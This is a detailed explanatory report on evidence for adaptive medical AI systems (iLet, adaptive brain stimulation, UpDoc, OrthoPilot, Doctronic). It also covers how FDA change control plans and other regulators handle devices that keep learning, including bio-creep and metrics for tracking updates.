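The iLet insulin system adapts more than most devices because it starts with only the wearer's body weight and works out everything else from their glucose. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) reports the main trial, which ran at 16 US centres under an investigational device exemption. For 13 weeks, 219 people aged six and over used the iLet, while 107 continued their usual way of taking insulin. Both groups had glucose sensors.

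| Result | iLet | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c, start and end | 7.9%, 7.3% | 7.7%, 7.7% |
| Time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, before and during the trial | 51%, 65% | 51%, 54% |
| Median time below 54 mg/dL | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Severe lows | 10, in 10 people | 3, in 2 people |
| Severe lows per 100 patient-years | 17.7 | 10.8 |

After adjustment for differences at the start, the iLet lowered HbA1c by 0.5 percentage points more than usual care did and kept glucose in the target range 2.6 hours longer each day.

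The evidence on severe lows is much weaker. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39), but with only 13 events, the trial could also have missed a real increase. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a range for the iLet's true rate from less than half to about nine times that of usual care. The sensor readings are more reassuring because they cover everyone throughout the trial and show almost no difference in time below 54 mg/dL.

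The trial recorded 244 adverse events in the iLet group and 10 in the other. Most of the 244 were episodes of high glucose, which the trial's medical monitor nearly always attributed to a failure of the infusion set, the tube and needle that carry insulin under the skin. The protocol required reports of these failures only from the iLet group, so the totals are weak evidence of which treatment was safer. No one in either group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids that can follow a lack of insulin.

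The trial did not isolate the benefit of adaptation. The iLet also automates dosing and removes the need to count carbohydrates, and its users had more unscheduled visits (64, compared with 12 in a group half the size). Treatment in the comparison group also varied, with about 30% already using pumps that adjust some insulin automatically and 36% using daily injections. When Russell and colleagues excluded everyone who had used such a pump before the trial, the HbA1c difference grew from 0.5 to 0.6 points.

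The researchers also did not compare frozen settings with continued learning, a comparison the adviser's maker could make. The sensor results offer a hint of what it might find, because the advantage appeared within the first four weeks and then stayed about the same. The iLet therefore either learns most of what it needs quickly or owes much of its benefit to automation.

The average improvement in this trial does not seem to mask a large group who did badly. The standard deviation of time in range fell from 19 to 9 percentage points among iLet users, and those with the highest starting HbA1c tended to gain the most. Still, not everyone gained much. According to *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a Dutch conference report, 43% of adults on the iLet with standard fast-acting insulins lowered their HbA1c by at least half a point, compared with 17% in usual care.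 About 9% of iLet users stopped using the device before the trial ended.

Two children had high glucose for long periods even though the iLet was giving the most insulin its algorithm allowed. The limit worked as designed, but doctors had to notice that the children needed more and prescribe additional long-acting insulin.

The FDA cleared the dosing software in May 2023, eight months after the results appeared. A later meta-analysis, *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, combines several studies and finds no statistical sign that their HbA1c results disagree. But the 2022 trial produced separate papers on adults, on children and on a third group who used a faster insulin. The meta-analysis also measures its outcomes at 13 weeks, so it may largely be counting one trial several times, in which case the agreement would not show that the results had been replicated.

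### Adaptive dosing against fixed dosing

Two smaller trials come closer to measuring the value of adaptation. In both, people with type 1 diabetes who inject their insulin received either adaptive software or a *bolus calculator*, which works out mealtime doses with a fixed formula.

*A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* reports the more encouraging result, from a 12-week randomised trial of 84 adults with glucose sensors. HbA1c fell from 8.6% to 8.1% with the adaptive app, which recommended new doses every week, and from 8.6% to 8.5% with a fixed mealtime calculator. The estimated benefit was 0.40 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.75), so it could be large or barely noticeable. No one had a severe episode of low blood sugar. The app also adjusted basal insulin, which the calculator did not do, so some of the benefit may come from regular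 attention to the basal dose.

The other trial found no benefit. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a systematic review, describes how Unsworth and colleagues tested ABC4D, which adapts mealtime doses by comparing the current situation with similar past ones. Participants used ABC4D and the fixed calculator for 12 weeks each, with a six-week break between them. Among the 33 people analysed, the share of daytime with glucose in the target range rose by 0.1 percentage points with ABC4D and by 1.9 points with the calculator, a difference that chance could easily explain.

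People accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's recommendations, compared with 93.5% of the calculator's, and when they changed a dose, they reduced ABC4D's by more. The trial cannot show whether ABC4D was no better than the calculator, or was better but its users did not trust it enough to benefit. A silent run could not have revealed the lower acceptance, because users would not have seen the recommendations.

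These trials make it plausible that learning helps in the basal-insulin adviser, but they do not show that it does. The adviser's patients have type 2 diabetes and take one basal dose a day, so a personal model has less to learn than it would for someone who also injects at every meal.

### Adaptive brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon implants electrodes whose electrical pulses relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Conventional stimulation stays at a constant strength. The adaptive version also records *beta activity*, a brain rhythm linked to stiffness and slow movement, and adjusts the strength as that rhythm changes. *Dual-threshold* mode uses an upper and a lower limit to guide the adjustment, and *single-threshold* mode uses one limit. Clinicians choose the limits for each patient. The device adapts from moment to moment under a fixed rule and does not retrain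 itself.

The same person can try both continuous and adaptive deep brain stimulation with the same implant, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of adaptation. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) reports on ADAPT-PD, the pivotal trial of Medtronic's system, in which participants already stable on continuous stimulation tried both kinds.

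The main goal was to maintain "on" time, the hours when symptoms are under control, without troublesome involuntary movements. EMJ's *Personalised Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* reports that 91% of those assessed in dual-threshold mode and 79% of those in single-threshold mode met this goal. Medtronic reports that "on" time increased over continuous stimulation by 1.3 hours a day for 40 people in dual-threshold mode and 0.6 hours for 35 people in single-threshold mode. HMP Global Learning Network, a publisher for health professionals, describes the increase as an exploratory result and reports no serious device-related harm in the ten-month follow-up.

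These percentages leave out many of the people who joined. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a review of the obstacles to clinical use, reports that 23 of the 68 participants dropped out of the analysis because they could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or their brain signal was too poor. If the 91% refers to the 40 people assessed in dual-threshold mode, about 36 met the goal, a little over half of the original 68.

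The share of people who kept the treatment also depends on which participants are counted. A conference abstract on the trial, *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement*, gives 98% in its full title. The review reports 43 people, or 63% of everyone enrolled. The higher figure presumably leaves out those who never got as far as choosing. A patient deciding whether to have the system switched on needs the lower figure, unless a test has already shown that their signal is good enough.

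Adaptive stimulation was better than continuous stimulation for roughly 45% to 65% of the people who could be compared, depending on the mode. For the rest it was no better or it was worse, and the review finds no reliable way to predict who will benefit. The people who went back to continuous stimulation also left the study, so the long-term results come only from those who liked adaptive stimulation.

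A smaller study, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, shows the same pattern more directly. Eight patients rated their symptoms at home during two weeks of each kind of stimulation. Well-being improved significantly for the group as a whole, but for only three patients when the researchers analysed each person separately. The other five may still have benefited, since two weeks of ratings may be too little to detect a modest improvement in one person. Six of the eight chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. In some cases, electrical artefacts caused the device to adjust stimulation wrongly.

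Patients in both studies knew which stimulation they were getting. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes ADAPT-PD's comparisons as unblinded, although the earlier conference abstract described a single-blind, randomised crossover trial. People who expect a new mode to help may feel better for that reason alone.

Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues avoided this problem with a blinded, randomised crossover trial. HMP Global Learning Network reports that motor control and quality of life were better than with carefully optimised conventional stimulation. The blinding makes expectation a less likely explanation. However, Omnicuris, a medical education site, reports that there were four participants, and the researchers had chosen which signals to use for each one individually.

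The FDA approved Medtronic's adaptive system in February 2025, about seven months before the main trial results appeared in a journal. The approval seems defensible even though the benefit varies so much. A patient who does not benefit can return to continuous stimulation, a fallback that basal insulin lacks, so a failed attempt usually means some weeks of adjustment.

### UpDoc, from a smart speaker to clearance

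UpDoc, which tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, is the product in this group most like the insulin adviser. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested an early form of it, a voice program on Amazon smart speakers. A clinician chose the starting dose, the glucose target and the rules for changing the dose. Patients reported their readings each day, and the program applied the rules. It did not learn from the patient or choose its own rules.

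The researchers screened 330 people at four Stanford clinics and enrolled 32. Half used the program for eight weeks. The others had their insulin adjusted by their usual clinician, kept an online log and got reminders from a smart speaker.

| Result after eight weeks | Voice program (16 people) | Usual care (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the glucose target | 13 | 4 |
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
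| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 automated | 1.6 |
| Average change in fasting glucose | 46 mg/dL lower | 23 mg/dL higher |
| Mild lows | 11 | 10 |
| Severe lows | 0 | 0 |

The benefit is large, and the difference in dose changes shown in the table probably explains most of it. A fixed rule that someone applies every few days can easily outperform a good doctor who rarely sees the patient. Patients in both groups saw a diabetes clinician only 1.3 times on average, and those visits were the usual-care group's main chance to get a new dose.

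The adviser could perform equally well against usual care even if its personal model contributed nothing, so the comparison with a fixed formula matters more.

The trial provides much less evidence about safety. None of the 16 users had a severe low, but by the rule of three, the risk over eight weeks could still be as high as almost 19%. The similar numbers of mild lows (11 and 10) are also hard to interpret, because patients in usual care kept less complete records and may have missed some.

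UpDoc later added a language model for the conversation. The FDA cleared the product on 23 December 2025, but the evidence the agency described did not include the trial. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists "Not applicable" under clinical studies. According to the company's summary, which the FDA (2025) released with the clearance letter, UpDoc performed no clinical testing for the application. It tested the software and its cybersecurity, and checked whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. It also argued that the product was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin-dosing system for type 2 diabetes.

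Oddly, the FDA classified both UpDoc and d-Nav under a regulation for calculators that predict lung function, with a product code for drug-dose calculators. An adviser that uses a fixed protocol could try to follow the same route, whether or not it reads a continuous glucose monitor. An adviser that uses a personal model would be harder to compare with d-Nav, because both UpDoc and d-Nav apply a treatment plan that a clinician has set up.

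The safeguards show what the FDA had in front of it:

- By default, each adjustment can change the dose by at most 20%, unless the clinician sets another limit. That allows 2 units for someone on 10 units, but 8 for someone on 40.
- Clinicians choose how often the dose may rise, from every three days to every ten. It can fall daily, but repeated decreases trigger a clinician's review.
- If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the software locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

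The last rule is a sensible way to handle open-ended conversation because the software does not have to interpret an unfamiliar symptom, but it still has to recognise that the patient has mentioned one. The public documents give no figures for how often the conversational agent misses a symptom or records a wrong number, and neither the 2023 trial nor the comparison with d-Nav covers this part of the product.

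UpDoc publicly introduced its patient-facing LLM for insulin management on 25 June 2026 (HLTH, *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management*, 2026), when it was entering its first deployments at major health systems (Innolitics, *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, 2026). If someone collects the data, these deployments will be the first real opportunity to measure conversational errors on a large scale.

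### Agents in hospitals and pharmacies

OrthoPilot, a far broader system, is a language model agent that searches hospital records, guidelines and medical literature, and proposes diagnoses, orders, surgical plans and rehabilitation for patients with bone, joint and muscle problems. It adapts by choosing what to look up for each case. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its development at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai and an unusually long series of tests.

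On past records from Ruijin, OrthoPilot averaged 82% on diagnostic questions. The underlying model alone averaged 62% when given the patient information available at the time in a fixed prompt. This comparison nearly isolates the benefit of choosing searches at run time, but OrthoPilot could also consult outside medical knowledge, and the researchers did not test a version that always made the same searches.

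At 60 other hospitals the average fell to 73%. Individual hospitals ranged from 46% to 94%, so one near the bottom would learn little from the average.

Thirty doctors then worked through 1,870 complex cases with and without OrthoPilot, at least six weeks apart. With OrthoPilot, the share of cases in which all three diagnoses were right and the surgical plan was of high quality rose from 16.6% to 27.2%. Both figures are low partly because the scoring allowed only about a quarter of the plans made without help to count as high quality. The share of cases with at least one wrong diagnosis, which is easier to interpret, fell from 22.1% to 11.8%.

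Finally, between September 2025 and April 2026, the hospital randomised 8,240 inpatients to ordinary care or care with OrthoPilot. Doctors made all final decisions. Patients in the OrthoPilot group went home sooner, the number of patients treated per bed rose from 11.90 to 13.06 over the eight months, and doctors and nurses reported less work. More patients said they had received adequate information (66% against 56%).

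None of these results shows that patients recovered better. Li, Zhang and colleagues set out to measure hospital efficiency, doctors' workload, nurses' work and patients' experience, but not complications or readmissions. A shorter stay is good only if patients are ready to leave and do not come back with an infection. The researchers acknowledge that they have not established a lasting clinical benefit after discharge. With more than 4,000 patients in each group, the trial was large enough to provide useful evidence about common complications, but unfortunately it did not include them as an outcome.

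Forty-two doctors rated their workload both with and without OrthoPilot, so at least some of them treated patients in both groups. What they learned from OrthoPilot could have improved their ordinary care, which would make the system look less useful than it is. The doctors also knew which patients had the AI's help, which may have affected their workload ratings.

Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic gives an AI agent more independence over a narrower task, renewing prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The state announced the pilot in January 2026. At launch it covered about 190 common drugs but excluded painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections, so the agent could not renew insulin.

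Doctors review the AI's first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI can renew drugs in that class by itself. Even if all 250 were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the drug, but the number of reviews is the same for every class. A needless renewal of an allergy tablet matters little, whereas a blood-pressure drug can harm someone whose kidneys have deteriorated since the last test.

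Doctronic had compared its AI with doctors on 500 urgent-care cases and reported that the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them. But urgent care mostly involves new complaints. In a renewal, the AI has to find out whether an old treatment still suits the patient, which may depend on changes the patient doesn't think to mention. Doctors' approval of the renewals is more relevant evidence, though it can only show that each one looked right at the time. The state would have to follow patients for months to find out how many had side effects or missed a test they needed.

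### How far a narrow success carries

| System | What differs between patients | Main comparison | Was adaptation isolated? | Official decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iLet | Learned insulin settings | Randomised trial, 326 people, 13 weeks | No | FDA clearance, 2023 |
| Adaptive brain stimulation | Thresholds and strength of stimulation | Two modes in the same people, 68 enrolled | Largely, but without blinding | FDA approval, 2025 |
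| UpDoc | The clinician's plan and the resulting doses | Randomised trial of an early version, 32 people, eight weeks | No | FDA clearance, 2025 |
| OrthoPilot | The records and tools it consults | Randomised deployment, 8,240 inpatients | Partly, on past records only | None reported |
| Doctronic | The patient's answers and drug history | 500 urgent-care cases | No | Permission from Utah, 2026 |

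None of the studies described here includes a silent run. This is understandable for the iLet, because a silent copy would learn from doses that someone else chose. A silent run of OrthoPilot would have been easy and could have shown how often live records arrived too late or incomplete.

Riskier systems also do not always have more evidence behind them. OrthoPilot, which only advises doctors, went through the largest trial, while UpDoc, which gives insulin doses directly to patients, reached the market without a clinical trial of the cleared version. The FDA could accept this because a clinician sets UpDoc's rules and an older product already worked in much the same way. Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) presents the narrow scope and predetermined clinical parameters as the direction the agency is heading.

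That reasoning holds only while the scope stays narrow. UpDoc's clearance supports the claim that software can safely carry out a doctor's dosing plan between visits, but it would not support a version that writes the plan itself, even if the app and its conversations looked the same to patients. The iLet does set its own doses, but it checks glucose every five minutes and can hold back insulin almost at once. Its record is therefore poor evidence for software that learns from a few finger-prick readings and recommends an injection that lasts all day.

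The maker of the basal-insulin adviser could therefore borrow UpDoc's safeguards and cite the iLet to show that a regulator will accept dosing software that learns. But it would have to run a trial to show that its personal model gives better doses than a fixed protocol in type 2 diabetes.

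## Getting changes approved in advance

If the trials succeed and a regulator authorises the insulin adviser, its personal models will keep learning, and its maker will want to improve the parts that all patients share. The Congressional Research Service notes that when a device has to change after authorisation, the FDA generally requires another submission, such as a new 510(k) or a supplement to a premarket approval. In a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP), the maker describes future changes and the tests they must pass. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then carry out those changes without applying again.

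Not every new configuration needs such a plan. The adviser is working as the FDA authorised when it raises a patient's dose from 14 units to 16, but the product changes if the maker rewrites the learning rule. A personal model that retrains overnight is harder to classify as either authorised operation or a changed product.

### Ordinary operation or a modification

The FDA's guidance contains no explicit test for telling a modification from an output of the authorised device. A reasonable test is what the agency could examine before authorisation. A new configuration is an output of the authorised device if the maker could specify the rule that produces the configurations and test it across the whole range it can reach. It is a modification if it needs its own test before a patient can safely use it.

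| Kind of variation | Probably ordinary operation | Probably a modification | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, different inputs | Another patient's readings lead to another dose | The software starts to read a new type of data | The FDA lists new inputs as modifications. The rest follows from the definition of "locked" |
| Tuned parameters | The dose factor moves within its authorised range | The maker changes the range or the rule that moves the factor | Inferred, with the iLet as a precedent |
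| Personal retraining | Nothing, unless the FDA accepts the whole retraining procedure as part of the device | A new personal model takes effect | The FDA's guidance covers automatic changes and changes for single patients. Counting every new model is inferred |
| Run-time selection | The agent chooses among tools that the FDA has reviewed | Someone adds or replaces a tool | Inferred |

The iLet precedent is indirect. The FDA cleared that software in May 2023, and *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) dates the first PCCP for an AI device authorised between 2023 and 2025 to the third quarter of 2023. The agency therefore seems to have accepted the iLet's learning as ordinary operation.

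The FDA does not define the boundary between tuning and retraining. A maker might call a model with thousands of parameters "tuned" to avoid the extra work, but nobody could test such a model across its whole range. If the adviser retrained nightly for each of 10,000 patients, it would produce 3.65 million new models a year. If each one counts as a modification, a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is the only practical route.

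An agent that could add its own tools would raise the same problem. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe medical agents that keep expanding their tools and data sources, but they say this is still an aspiration. Under the test above, each added tool would be a modification, even if no human had chosen it.

### What the FDA expects in a plan

Congress gave PCCPs a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the device statute. A maker needs no new 510(k) or premarket approval supplement for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The device must keep its intended use, and a 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to the older device it was compared with. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes and require makers to notify it if the device does not work as intended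 under the plan.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for AI devices. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, date it to 18 August. It replaced the December 2024 version and has the same three parts. Unlike the statute, neither version binds manufacturers.

In the *description of modifications*, the maker lists each planned change and the reason for it. The 2024 text recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often updates will occur, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every device will receive the same change.

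The *modification protocol* describes how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. The maker has to keep test data away from the people developing the model. It compares each new version with both the original device and the version before it.

The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change on its own, how one change affects another, and the combined effect of all the changes.

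One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care monitor that warns when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a fixed margin of the original. If the new model meets these criteria, the maker can release it. In another version of the example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this, but the plan included no method for testing predictions, so the new claim needs a new submission even though the change improves the device.

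### Automatic and local changes

The FDA will consider plans in which software changes itself but acknowledges that they are more complex. It suggests that makers set limits, or "guardrails", on automatic updates and discuss them with the agency before applying. The adviser's envelope could serve as its guardrails.

A *global* change is the same on every device. With *local adaptation*, devices change differently, for example to suit one hospital or one patient, and the maker has to explain which local conditions justify a change.

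The FDA's 2024 guidance has no worked example of software that retrains itself in one patient. The closest example is software that recommends ventilator settings. Its maker retrains the model for patients with a particular condition at particular sites, checks the recommendations against patient outcomes and harms, and installs the new model only where it applies.

The ventilator example also shows how strictly the FDA expects makers to follow a plan. If the maker has to use a different *reference standard* (the method for deciding the right answer) from the one in its protocol, it must submit a new application, even though the plan listed the change to the device.

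A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the statute. Selling it is illegal, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. An update that fails its tests does not break the plan, as long as the maker records the failure and withholds the update. When updates are automatic, the software has to do both itself, because nobody will be watching when a model fails.

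Changing the plan generally requires a new submission too. If the FDA and the maker cannot agree on a plan during the original review, the maker can withdraw it and the agency may still authorise the device. The adviser's maker could therefore first sell a version whose personal models freeze after 30 days, and later apply for permission to let them keep learning.

### A short plan for the insulin adviser

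In this example, a personal model can change every two weeks instead of every night. As before, the figures are only illustrative.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | The software may replace a patient's personal model with one retrained on that patient's readings |
| Type and frequency | Automatic and local, at most every two weeks, and only after 14 new fasting readings |
| Guardrails | The dose limits, types of input, model size and intended use stay the same |
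| Data | Training leaves out the 14 most recent readings, which serve as the test |
| Fixed cases | In 200 standard cases, the new model never proposes more insulin for lower glucose, with everything else the same |
| Accuracy | On the 14 test readings, the average prediction error is at most 1 mg/dL worse than that of the current model, and at most 1 mg/dL worse than that of the original starting model |
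| Release | If the new model fails, the patient keeps the current one. After three failures in a row, a clinician takes over |
| Records and notices | The software saves each model with its data and test results, and tells the patient and the clinic when a new one takes effect |
| Impact assessment | The maker considers wrong readings, simultaneous changes to the shared software, and small losses that add up |

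Suppose a patient loses weight and needs less insulin. The software retrains that patient's model on recent readings, and once the new model passes its tests, the plan allows it to take effect without a new application. The maker may also find that the adviser works well for people on steroids. The plan cannot be used to add them, however good the data are, because they are outside the device's intended use.

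For the accuracy test, the software predicts the patient's glucose after the doses they took and compares the prediction with the reading. This doesn't require estimating what other doses would have done. But because the latest readings are set aside, the newest data used to train each model is already two weeks old when the model starts.

A more serious weakness is the small number of readings. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 20 mg/dL, the average error over 14 mornings is uncertain by about 3 mg/dL, three times the permitted margin. The test will catch a badly wrong model but not a slightly worse one, so the maker must still show, with thousands of replayed and simulated patients, that the retraining procedure usually produces good models.

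Global and local changes can also interfere with each other, and IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) advises makers to consider this carefully. For example, the adviser's maker might improve the shared starting model when 10,000 patients have personal models built from the old one. Erasing the personal models would discard what the software has learned about each patient, while retraining them all from the new starting model would put 10,000 untested models into use at once. The safest course is probably to give new patients the new starting model and move existing patients over in stages.

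### How often makers use PCCPs

Few makers have PCCPs, although the counts differ. Eglovitch reports that *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them in 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) for 2024, and Innolitics counts 30 of 295 clearances (10%) in 2025. The last two counts add up to 58 plans in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three, so the researchers must have used different sources or definitions.

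Public information about the plans is incomplete. Dabek and colleagues found all four elements they looked for in 72% of the 43 devices: a list of modifications, a protocol, a plan for notifying users and an impact assessment. They consider the low use of these plans a missed opportunity and think some barriers remain unidentified. One likely barrier is that makers must plan and justify changes before they know whether the product will sell.

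Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, was updated under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the retrained version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set, and the new version could not perform worse than the old one in subgroups. Fibresolve is a locked device, so it changes only when its maker updates it for everyone.

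No publicly known PCCP seems to let software change itself automatically for individual patients. When the FDA issued its guidance in December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as locked. The iLet is an exception, but the description fits most of the others. The adviser's maker would therefore probably be asking the FDA for something new.

### Change rules in Europe, the United Kingdom and Japan

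In the EU, the AI Act and medical device law can both apply to the same update. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes that the maker defined during the original assessment and recorded in the technical documentation are exempt. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this record must be, and that EU device law has no direct equivalent of "substantial modification".

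Under the Medical Device Regulation, an update to a model may count as a *significant change* and require a new conformity assessment. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026), the cost and paperwork often lead makers not to update a model once it is on the market. A maker could satisfy the AI Act's exemption and still need a new assessment under device law. Until the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to medical devices in August 2028, device law will in practice decide whether an update needs a new assessment.

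In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding PCCPs to device law. Freyer and colleagues welcome this but object that a plan can include only changes the maker foresees. They think the proposal fails to accommodate models that learn continuously, or agents that search databases whose contents keep changing. The objection is weaker for the adviser, because its maker can foresee the retraining procedure, the limits and the tests, even if not the model that a given patient will end up with. It is not yet clear whether a notified body would accept a plan based on the procedure, limits and tests.

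Britain's 2002 device regulations do not provide for PCCPs. The MHRA intends to introduce them as part of its wider reform, and in 2023 it published guiding principles for them with the FDA and Health Canada.

Japan has had a comparable system, called IDATEN, since 2020. The regulator confirms a maker's plan for changes. Once the maker has met the plan's criteria, it notifies the authorities of the change instead of seeking approval for it. This process suits a yearly update of the shared model. Notifying the authorities of every patient's new model would be unworkable, so a maker in Japan would probably have to argue that adapting to each patient is part of the device's ordinary operation.

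IMDRF warns that some countries may not accept PCCPs at all and others may not allow changes for individual patients. A maker that sells the adviser internationally may therefore need a version with frozen personal models for some markets, and separate evidence that this version works.

### When an outside supplier changes the model

An adviser that talks to patients will probably rely on another company's language model. If the supplier replaces that model, the medical device changes even though its maker has not changed any code. The new version may write better sentences but be worse at recognising that "I feel shaky" can mean low blood sugar.

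The maker remains responsible for the finished device, so it needs a contract that fixes the model version and guarantees notice before the supplier withdraws it. It could also run a copy of an open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody else can change it. Either way, old versions eventually become insecure or lose support. A PCCP could permit a move to a new version, but the maker would have to write the tests before knowing what the next model is like. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that the FDA's discussion paper suggests rerunning the benchmarks on modified devices. For the adviser, those tests should include every conversation in which a patient describes a dangerous low. If the new version misses two warnings that the old one caught, the maker should not switch, even if the average score has improved a lot.

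Suppliers may refuse to tell device makers how they trained a model. The FDA has raised the idea of a confidential *master file*, a tool it already uses for other components and materials. The supplier would give the agency information about the model, and makers could cite the file in their applications without seeing it. This would help the FDA's reviewers, but the maker still wouldn't know what had changed and would have to find any new faults by testing. A master file would be more useful if the supplier also had to update it and warn makers before each change.

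A maker may also use a language model as a judge to choose between possible updates. If it tries 20 equally good versions of the adviser, and the judge's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will on average be almost 1.9 points above the true value, so the winner will look like an improvement. The FDA's discussion paper does not specify what evidence a change selected this way needs. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of the change under the modification protocol. Tests on new cases would remove the apparent gain that came from chance, and independent clinicians could notice whether the new version had merely learned to produce answers that the judge scores highly.

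### How acceptable updates can add up to a bad one

If a maker allows each update to be slightly worse than the last, the product can become much worse without ever failing a test. Suppose clinicians accept 95% of the adviser's doses, and an update passes if that share falls by no more than one percentage point. After ten updates, the share could be down to 85%. The biostatistician Jean Feng and colleagues studied this problem, known as *bio-creep* in drug research, where each new drug may be slightly less effective than the one it is compared with. In their simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under approval rules that did not limit the overall rate of wrong approvals. Rules with such a limit curbed bad updates while still approving most good ones.

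The FDA advises comparing each new version with both the original and the current version, which prevents the simplest form of bio-creep. If no version may be more than one point worse than the original, the total loss cannot exceed one point unless the tests are wrong.

For personal models, this protection is much weaker, because the original is the shared starting model, which was never adapted to the patient. Suppose its average prediction error for one patient is 25 mg/dL, and two months of learning reduce the error to 15. The next 11 updates could each add 1 mg/dL and still meet the accuracy criteria in the plan above. In about five months, the error would reach 26, and the patient would have lost the whole benefit of personal learning. The maker should therefore also compare each new model with the best one that patient has had.

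Harmful updates can also pass a test by chance. If a test wrongly passes 5% of harmful updates, the probability that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A maker can reduce this to about 5% by setting the error rate of each test at 0.5%, but it then needs more test data. With 10,000 patients and 26 possible updates a year for each, the adviser could test 260,000 models a year. If 1% of those were harmful and the test missed 5% of them, about 130 harmful models would reach patients every year.

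Reusing the same test data makes the problem worse, as it does with public benchmarks. The maker can collect new test cases, but then it can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from easier cases.

### Learning, potential and retention

Researchers at the FDA have proposed three measures that separate the effects of a new model from those of new data. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, write S(M | D) for the score of model M on test data D. The score can be any suitable measure of performance. If V is the number of the current update, the first two measures are:

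learning = S(M_V | D_V) − S(M_(V−1) | D_V)

potential = S(M_(V−1) | D_(V−1)) − S(M_(V−1) | D_V)

*Learning* is how much better the new model does than the old one on the new data. *Potential* is how much worse the old model does on the new data than on the old data, which is how far performance would have dropped without an update. It is negative if the new data are easier.

*Retention* is the new model's weighted average score on all earlier sets of test data. Recent sets count more because old data may no longer represent current patients. A set t updates older than the most recent earlier set gets a weight proportional to e^(−0.5t).

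Suppose clinicians judge two versions of the adviser on last year's and this year's patients, and accept these shares of their doses:

| | Last year's patients | This year's patients |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 80% |
| New model | 84% | 88% |

This year's patients are harder, and the update made up for most of the difference. Learning is 88 − 80 = 8 points, and potential is 90 − 80 = 10 points. The change in the reported score always equals learning minus potential, here −2 points, so if the maker reports only each model's score on its own year's patients, the adviser seems to have slipped from 90% to 88%. Retention is 84%, so the new model is six points worse than the old one on the kind of patients the clinic had last year. If the clinic still treats many such patients, the maker may not want to release the update.

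Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on software that classifies chest X-rays by whether they show a disease. They trained an initial model, updated it four times, and repeated the whole process 25 times. Each step used 1,050 patients for training, 150 for validation and 300 for testing, half of them with the disease. They simulated changes in a hospital's patients by gradually mixing in images from another collection or another type of X-ray equipment.

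When one group of patients gradually replaced another, learning closely followed potential, and the usual score and retention stayed fairly stable. The researchers then froze all but the last layer of the network, which left it less able to adapt. Learning then stayed below potential and the usual score gradually fell, but retention remained stable. Together, the three measures showed that the model had retained what it had learned about the old patients but was failing to learn about the new ones.

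In the last experiment, the data came from three groups of patients in turn. Potential and learning jumped whenever a new group appeared. The model scored highest at the second update, when potential was lowest, which suggests that the high score came more from easier data than from a better model.

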